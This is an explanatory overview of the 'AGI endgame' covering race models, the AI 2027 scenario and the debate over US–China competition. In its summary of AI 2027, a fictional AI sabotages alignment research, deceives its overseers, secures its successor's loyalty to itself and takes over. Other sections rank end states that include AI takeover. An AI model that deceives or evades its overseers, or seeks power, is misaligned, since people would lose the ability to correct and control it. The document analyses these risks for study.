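# The AGI endgame: the default course of AI development and the proposals to steer it

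## What an AGI endgame is

The AGI endgame is the last phase of the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something stronger, together with the lasting state of the world that results. The word "endgame" comes from chess, where it means the stage when few pieces are left and one careless move can decide the game. Writers on AI safety have used the phrase for a period of time, a kind of research and a list of possible futures. All three uses concern the same practical problem, which is that companies and states are competing to build ever more capable AI, and people disagree about where that competition leads and whether anyone could steer it somewhere better.

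### The basic terms

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the term's popularity to researchers' frustration in the late 1990s and early 2000s with machines like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do little else. The researchers wanted a name for their field's older ambition of building a broadly capable machine.

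People disagree about where the line falls, and even about whether AI has already crossed it. *AGI is Here*, a forum post of February 2026, argues that two models released that month, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, have the abilities that would have counted as AGI in 2018: novel reasoning, planning, and pursuit of goals. A writer in The Wire China sets a higher bar, systems that match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks, and says it is contested whether AGI is even near. Participants in a discussion of AGI and global risk, reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), wanted to define advanced AI by a few consequential abilities: automating large parts of research and development, working alone over long periods, or shifting military and strategic outcomes. This approach seems more useful because a government can act on that list without first settling what "general" means.

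Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Its definition also varies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a system more capable than large organisations of humans. In Herrington's forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, ASI exists when no human can beat the machine more than half the time at any real-world task that people do on a computer. A system could meet Herrington's definition but not the first if it beat every specialist one at a time but lost to a company of ten thousand people who divide the work.

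The distance between AGI and superintelligence matters because it might be short. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help engineers with AI research, the research yields better systems, and those help more. The same loop can run through chip design and manufacturing capacity, while each advance draws in more investment. Researchers call the result an intelligence explosion, and the paper says its early stages are arguably visible in the role that coding agents now play in AI engineering. That is suggestive at most, since help with the code does not show that the whole loop will keep accelerating. *From AGI to ASI* treats such recursive improvement as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling up AGI, a change of technical paradigm, and large collectives of AI agents. It says frictions are likely along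 the way.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, so they are an obvious starting point for regulating AI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments already treated computing power and large training runs as a choke point.

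Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Herrington considers the technical problem solved only when people can specify an abstract human preference to any AI, and the AI has a known probability above 90% of following it in situations unlike its training. Solving the technical problem would still not settle whose preference the AI follows.

### The companies at the frontier

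Frontier companies train the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Their rivals include Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Nora Ammann counts at least three companies that take turns having the best model, and adds that developers who publish their models for anyone to download keep catching up.

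Some AI developers have long declared AGI their aim. OpenAI's mission, as Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023) quotes it, is to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and DeepMind's is to "solve intelligence". *Pathways to AGI* notes that some developers now treat AGI as a step towards a more ambitious goal, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly prefers to call "superintelligence". Altman has also predicted AGI within a few years. Such statements deserve some caution because, as The Wire China reports, the companies use the prospect of losing to China to argue for new energy infrastructure. The hundreds of billions of dollars they are investing are better evidence that they are serious about these goals.

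### What people mean by "endgame"

Conjecture, an AI safety company, uses "endgame" most bluntly, to mean that little time is left before AGI. Its post of 18 February 2023 opens by declaring that "we are now in the end-game for AGI, and we (humans) are losing". Conjecture gives three reasons. It sees a significant probability of AGI in less than five years. It thinks nobody has a solution for safety: no one can make language models reliably truthful, explain how large models reach their decisions, or predict what the next model will be able to do. And it sees developers racing.

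The argument for the first ground is weak. The writers say they can think of no obstacle that would remain after six months of effort. They ask readers to say whether they know of one but not to reveal what it is, so nobody can check the argument. The forecast's five years end in February 2028, so its outcome is not yet known.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, uses "endgame" to describe safety research that people could not or did not do ahead of time, and so have to do in the last moments before (or even after) someone is running AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can test an AGI's source code for bugs before the code exists.

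Byrnes objects to two conclusions that people draw from this. The first is that, because endgame safety matters so much, the field should reach the endgame as soon as possible. He replies that this amounts to putting every safety researcher into hibernation for some number of years, because the endgame still comes, but without the work they would have done in those years. The second is that researchers should save their resources for later, when they will know what AGI looks like. Byrnes agrees that they will know more then, but says they will also be in a rush, because someone less careful will probably deploy if they hold back. Hiring a hundred times as many people does not make the work go a hundred times faster, and it takes years to clarify basic concepts and persuade a field to accept them. Researchers might even discover that the whole approach is wrong when they have no time left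 to start again.

A commenter under the post gave a better reason for haste. Suppose AI systems are about to do much of the research themselves, and three companies have the strongest models, one of them largely devoted to safety. Perhaps a third of the automated research would then go to safety. If that point came two years later, after five firms less interested in safety had caught up, the share would drop to an eighth. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument fails if AI short of AGI cannot do useful alignment research or if people cannot trust it to. But it shows that the best time for an endgame to begin depends on who will be in it.

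In the debate over competition between the United States and China, the endgame starts once one country has won the race to build powerful AI. A former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team asked what happens if the United States builds it first, and even does so safely, given that China could still build it afterwards.

Ammann uses the term "endgame sketches" for stories of how the transition could go well. She thinks a sketch is useful only if it fits the writer's best guess about how the world works and addresses the known ways of failing. Her own sketch, written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, tries to avoid two of these failures. In the first, one actor, human or machine, gets far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else. In the second, no one does, and competition gradually eliminates everything people value that gives no competitive advantage.

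Herrington is interested in the final position more than in the moves. The post is a reaction to the view that either people align AGI and live happily or everyone dies. It sorts futures by a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone creates ASI, whether AI ends up in control of the planet's resources with no means for humans to regain it, and whether ten companies or fewer control the technology. Twelve end states result, from best to worst:

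1. Aligned ASI in the hands of a few firms, with society choosing its values and with regard for animals and perhaps for AI itself
2. ASI under the control of many people or groups
3. No ASI, because humanity chooses not to build it or cannot
4. Aligned ASI that benefits humans alone, possibly with factory farming still in place
5. ASI aligned to the company or government that created it
6. Misaligned AI that does not take over
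7. AI takeover with good results for humans
8. AI takeover that leaves humans alive but worse off than today
9. A catastrophe, whether or not AI caused it, from which technology has not recovered a century later
10. The death of everyone, or of more than 99.9% of people
11. AI takeover that leaves people in lives they would rather not live
12. AI that optimises for human suffering

Herrington ranks the entries by personal preference and calls some of them extremely unlikely. A world that never builds superintelligence comes third, ahead of several in which superintelligence exists and has not taken over. A world that solves alignment but whose AI serves only its makers comes no higher than fifth.

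Calling any of these an endgame assumes that the world will settle down. It has not done so yet, and Herrington concedes that history looks something like a moral random walk. There are two reasons to expect a change, though both are guesses. Science may approach a ceiling over the next 100 to 200 years or more, and a ruling superintelligence would probably have stable values. When a reader objected that a catastrophe is an event and not a trajectory, Herrington made the weaker claim that these states would dominate for some centuries or millennia.

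So, depending on how the term is used, the endgame may be under way already, may start when dangerous AI first runs or once somebody has won, or may be a century off. All these uses describe a limited period in which people's choices fix a lasting result. The period has to end, because otherwise later generations could correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and the result has to last, because otherwise this is ordinary politics with higher stakes. *From AGI to ASI* gives some reason to doubt that there is one such period, since it suggests that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step.

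### Two meanings of "default"

Most warnings about the endgame concern a default path, but writers mix two meanings of "default": the most likely future and the future in which nobody deliberately intervenes. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a conditional claim. They think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely on a default path where AI keeps scaling and nobody agrees to slow down. Conjecture's phrase "AGI by default very soon" is a forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that "the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe", including human extinction, which could be read as a prediction or as a warning about inaction.

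The two meanings give different figures when intervention is likely. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if states reach no agreement and 5% if they do, and think an agreement is 60% likely. The risk without intervention is then 50%. In her most likely future, which includes an agreement, it is 5%. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. These figures are consistent, but someone who takes "50% by default" as her overall forecast will think her more than twice as pessimistic as she is. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because someone who hears only the 23% may see less need for an agreement, even though the figure is that low only because an agreement is likely.

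The conditional meaning is the useful one for comparing proposals. It defines the default path as the course AI development takes if present incentives continue and nobody coordinates to change them. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, modelled the choice of whether to accelerate AGI development and reached the conditional conclusion that incentives will keep favouring speed until someone designs ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. They acknowledge that the model leaves out much of the real competition. The default path is also a little hard to define because governments already intervene. The United States, for instance, restricts exports of advanced chips to China. "No intervention" can therefore only mean no intervention beyond what already exists.

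A default path also depends on decisions that people could make differently. It is easy to forget this and assume that because nobody has intervened, nobody could. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds this mistake in two essays about AGI, one of them by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that the essays present AGI as inevitable, when its development has been shaped by contested technical decisions, enormous investments and institutional rivalry. People who warn of disaster can make the same mistake.

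A designed path is a course that people choose in advance and pursue through rules, agreements or choices about what to build. *What does success look like*, a forum post, argues that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because someone had a plan and some people followed it, rather than because everyone kept reacting to emergencies. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is more tentative. It expresses nervousness about fumbling towards AGI but acknowledges that humanity has often muddled through before. These are judgements, and there are no past AGI transitions to test them against.

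### Who, how fast and for what end

Anyone who takes a position on the endgame has to say who builds advanced AI, how fast, and for what end. The builder might be one company, one state, an international project, anyone who can get the chips, or nobody. The pace determines how much time remains for the slow work that Byrnes describes. The end includes whose purposes the AI serves and whether people want a tool that leaves decisions to them or a superintelligence that makes decisions itself. Leaving all this to the market is also an answer, since it means that whoever can pay builds whatever sells, as fast as competition pushes them. The three answers can't be chosen separately. A country determined to be first cannot set its own pace while a rival is close behind, and a government that wants to go slowly needs some control over everyone else who is building.

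## How competition can produce an outcome nobody wants

Competition can lead AI developers to take risks that they would all rather avoid. A large prize for finishing first and a trade-off between care and speed are enough to cause this, even if no developer is malicious or unusually reckless.

### A race between two companies

In this example with invented numbers, two equally capable companies are racing to build the first AGI, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. The winner's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company was careful and a 20% chance if it was hasty. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty company beats a careful one 90% of the time. A company values its own safe win at 100, its rival's safe win at 20, and a catastrophe at 0, whoever causes it.

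If both are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57. The other combinations work the same way:

| A company's choice | Value to it if the rival is careful | Value to it if the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 57 | 23.9 |
| Haste | 73.9 | 48 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush, each ends up with 48 instead of 57, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 20%. They might rush even if they foresee this outcome. A promise to be careful doesn't help unless someone can enforce it, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's analysts have applied it to the United States and China.

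The result depends on how much a company minds losing. Let v be the value it puts on its rival's safe win, which was set at 20 earlier. Against a careful rival, haste is worth 72 + 0.095v and care is worth 47.5 + 0.475v, so haste is better only if v is below about 64. Against a hasty rival, haste is worth 40 + 0.4v and care is worth 9.5 + 0.72v, so haste is better until v reaches about 95. Whatever the rival does, haste is therefore better if v is below about 64, and care is better if v is above about 95.

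Between those values, each company is careful only if it trusts the other to be. At v = 80, a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 45% likely to be careful too. At v = 70, that threshold rises to 79%. Reassuring companies about their rivals can therefore solve the problem if they mind losing only moderately. Companies that badly want to win need a penalty for haste, or a share in the rival's success large enough to raise v.

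### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more general version of this race, in which any number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

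The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, most of the difference between teams comes from capability, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Each team gets 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster, and 1 − e from another team's success, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The companies in the example above, with v = 20, have an enmity of 0.8.

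The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so:

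s = µ/(en) if µ < en, and s = 1 otherwise.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both agreed on total safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, since a strong team will probably win without taking them. The most capable team still wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] when µ is above it.

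If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, compared with s(1 − e) for losing, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose and still be sure of winning. With full enmity (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster. For n teams with capabilities spread uniformly between 0 and µ, the average chance of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. When µ is above e, it is higher by (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

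Putting some values into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a higher µ. More teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. For example, at e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

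Surprisingly, the race is safest in every case when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. At full enmity, it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for more transparency between developers, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. With low enmity and a low µ, public information can be safer than private, as the second row shows.

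The interventions they suggest would mostly reduce enmity between teams or the number of teams. Teams could share technology, agree on common aims or merge. They also suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

The model shows that the danger can be high even when every team understands it perfectly and nobody makes a mistake. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows µ for AI and no real developer can get total safety just by choosing it.

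### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about such a race. It mainly follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the best models, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival.

In late 2025 OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. China, short of chips, responds by gathering its best researchers around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

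OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the company can check honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 learns to treat honesty rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4.

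The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4, and the story splits at that vote.

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Engineers apply quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning. During 2028, the AI systems on each side persuade their own military that the other is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries hand over more control. The AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests. In mid-2030, the successor they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

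In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside researchers, proves the deception and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. The president responds by taking most of the computing power of five other American companies and selling it to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50% and makes up for the delay. OpenBrain goes on to build aligned superintelligence, while DeepCent, with no time to spare, adopts an alignment method that fails. The two AIs bargain over the future, and the American one gets most of it. By 2030 a bloodless coup has removed the Chinese government, and there is a world government under obvious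 American control.

Competition drives many of these steps, including OpenBrain's choice of research, the theft, the refusal of China's offer and the arms build-up. It also explains why China's AI ends up misaligned in the slowdown ending. It doesn't explain why Agent-4 is misaligned, since a developer with no rivals could use the same training method and make the same mistake. But that developer could stop when the warning came without a rival catching up, while in the story the two-month gap is the main argument against stopping. Even in the slowdown ending, when researchers ask for more time before building superintelligence, OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

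A story with this many steps is less likely than any one of them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The scenario's writers call the slowdown ending a forecast, not a recommendation, and think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4.

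*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the speed predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation and the amount by which AI sped up AI research were lower than predicted.

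The 65% depends partly on how they combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. They also graded their own predictions, though they published each one and how it turned out.

At 65% of the original speed, the scenario would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

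The error about OpenBrain's lead matters more for the argument about competition. The scenario put the lead over other companies at three to nine months, but by early 2026 the best American company seemed to be ahead by two months at most. In the Armstrong model with public information, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a smaller lead means a more dangerous winner. Slower progress gives everyone more time to prepare, but it doesn't increase how long the leading company could stop without being overtaken. The grading covers only 2025, so we can't use it to judge whether a committee would vote to continue after a warning like the one about Agent-4.

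### The outcomes people fear

In the race ending, humans lose control, meaning they can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The slowdown ending avoids this, but it leaves ten to twenty executives and officials in charge of superintelligence. Some of them think about taking over the world. They can tell themselves that if they wait, the president will make the AIs loyal to him personally, and the president can tell himself the same about a company's chief executive. As in the race, but on a smaller scale, each person is tempted to seize power because someone else might. In the story, they hold back partly because everyone in the group can read the others' conversations with the AI, and partly because researchers can read the AI's reasoning and would notice a secret loyalty.

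War could come before anyone builds superintelligence. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China considers going to war because America is about to gain a lead that China could never close. Merging American companies' computing power creates that lead. The merger also gives OpenBrain time to make its AI safer and puts unprecedented power in a few hands. A policy can therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI while making war and concentration of power more likely.

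Humans could also lose influence slowly, without a takeover, a coup or a war. People usually call this gradual disempowerment, after the paper of that name. Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at one kind of work after another. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies no longer depends much on its citizens' work or taxes, so it has less reason to care what they want. Citizens still vote, but they rely on AI to advise them how, and they may find it hard to insist on anything the economy doesn't reward.

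No single step looks like a disaster, and a country that refuses one may fall behind others. The slowdown ending hints at this when it compares the government to that of a poor country sitting on giant oil fields. Aligned AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this outcome, because every system might faithfully serve its owner while the owners compete. The argument seems weaker where voters act early, because people who still hold political power could use it to tax AI and keep a share of the proceeds. They would have to do so before their bargaining power declined.

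### Three risks of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that in a race between the United States and China, either country could be overtaken, start a war or lose control of its AI.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the country that started the race. The risk of being overtaken differs from the other two because it mainly harms the country that loses. A country that treats this as its only risk will conclude that it should go faster. The paper's case against racing is that going faster increases the risks both countries share.

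A race could lead to war in several ways. Automated weapons leave people less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might let AI decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, is a precedent. Governments might also misjudge who is stronger, because they can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure an AI's military value. Both sides might therefore expect to win. A state might also attack because it fears its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage, especially if it can see an intelligence explosion under way. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict was already possible.

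There are also reasons to doubt that states would fight over this. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear power is extremely dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. But according to the paper, fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack even if the fear is mistaken. That seems right, but it means the risk depends on what leaders believe, which is very hard to predict.

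A race raises the risk of losing control because it leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. The least cautious developer can also determine the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

The paper also quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. In the two-company example their v would be negative, a level of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

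### If safety does not cost speed

Both models assume that only the first AI matters, that the developers choose once, and that they all know the odds. Real developers compete for years and can respond to what their rivals do, which gives them chances to punish rivals for rushing or to build trust.

Companies can also be wrong about the risk. Suppose a company in the example believes that haste brings a 6% chance of catastrophe, when the true figure is 20%. It will choose haste against a careful rival for any v up to about 98, instead of 64. With v just below 98, the company hardly minds losing, but it still cuts corners. The committee in the race ending makes a similar mistake when it trusts the quick fixes. Competition may encourage this wishful thinking, but reducing competition wouldn't necessarily stop it.

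The most important assumption is that safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states this as a fact, with a reference but no measurements. If it is false, and a hasty company beats a careful one only half the time, the dilemma disappears, because care is worth 7.5 more than haste whatever the rival does and whatever v is. The dilemma also disappears if safety slows a company only slightly. With v at 20, care is always the better choice if a hasty company beats a careful one less than about 59% of the time, and haste is always better only above about 62%.

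A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the Armstrong model, suggested that developers might have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. A company whose assistant deletes files or invents answers will lose business, so it has a reason to make the assistant reliable. The suggestion is much less plausible for faults that stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, so no customer can notice anything wrong with it. Agent-4 does excellent research, and the company's leaders would rather explain away the only evidence of trouble. The market may therefore reward a lot of safety work but not the work that prevents a catastrophe.

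Even where safety does slow development, the effect can be temporary. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-2 is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was three months earlier. A three-month delay would matter little to a company with a nine-month lead, but OpenBrain had a lead of only two months.

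## Accepting the race: winning it or keeping it stable

If safety takes time, only a developer with a long lead can take that time without falling behind. So some people who expect a dangerous race want their own side to be far ahead. Others worry about how a rival will react if it sees somebody pulling away, and would settle for a race that doesn't end in a war. Both groups assume that the race will go on and that China wants much the same prize as the United States, which some people dispute.

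### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him that April. According to Aalborg University, which assigns the essays as course reading, he was fired after raising security concerns and later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in rapid AI progress.

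*The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay in *Situational Awareness* that makes the military case, uses the 1991 Gulf War as its main example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligence, which would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's was, and a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. He expects that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers. Whether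 being first would bring that much power is one of the main disagreements about the endgame.

Aschenbrenner fears who might get this power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup, but a dictator with a robot army wouldn't need them and could stay in power indefinitely. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants societies that can notice and correct their mistakes. That is a better argument than an appeal to American virtue, but it also counts against an American monopoly. He admits that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he can only hope that America's constitutional system would hold.

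The last essay in the series, *Parting Thoughts*, concludes that "America must lead" and that this rules out a pause. It also says that the safety risks are real and that nobody will manage them by improvising.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar position with more emphasis on alliances. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would have military superiority and offer its supporters a share of AI's benefits. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the offer too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as ChinaTalk quotes him. He also wants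 democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

The US government made winning its official aim in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. Many of them remove obstacles, such as slow permits for data centres. Others promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, explore ways to check where exported chips end up, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits, which is a less dramatic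 idea of victory than Aschenbrenner's. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow the improvement of their models enough for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But he still held that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises this argument.

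Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger without demonstrating it. To turn a better model into a drone force, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units, and the country with the best model may not be the best at any of those. Bauschard also asks why AI that could escape human control would stay obedient to the Chinese government. Amodei has an answer to that, since he treats domination as the danger that remains if China does keep control. The objection about drones is stronger, because a Chinese lead would have the effect Amodei fears only if it were in something that wins wars and lasted long enough for China to deploy it.

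### How to stay ahead

Most plans for keeping America ahead start with chips. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that of the controllable factors that could let China close the gap, the most significant is advanced chips and the tools for making them. Feith (2026) similarly told the Senate that China has world-class engineers and enormous energy resources, but that compute will probably decide the contest and export controls are helping to widen America's lead in compute.

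Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains why a lead in chips might grow. A company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms sooner. Its models then help build their successors, which also takes compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, according to another estimate. China can't easily close the gap because it lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

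In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected chips to hold China back much less. He thought its older manufacturing process was good enough, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. That would favour China, which had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as America had in total. So far Anthropic seems closer to right about chips, since executives at leading Chinese AI companies complain about the shortage. The Huawei figures are less certain because they come from company roadmaps.

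Chinese companies still manage to use American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips is easier than smuggling them, because American law restricts their sale but not remote access to them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole by 369–22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

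Chinese companies also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra puts the American lead at six to nine months and thinks it could be around 18 months without distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to make the practice clearly illegal and to help American companies share information about it. The company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and outsiders can't easily check Chhabra's estimate.

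Instead of distilling a model, a thief could steal the model itself by copying its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered it trivial for China to infiltrate American AI companies. If spies stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion and finish first by taking less care. Export controls would still limit how many copies China could run.

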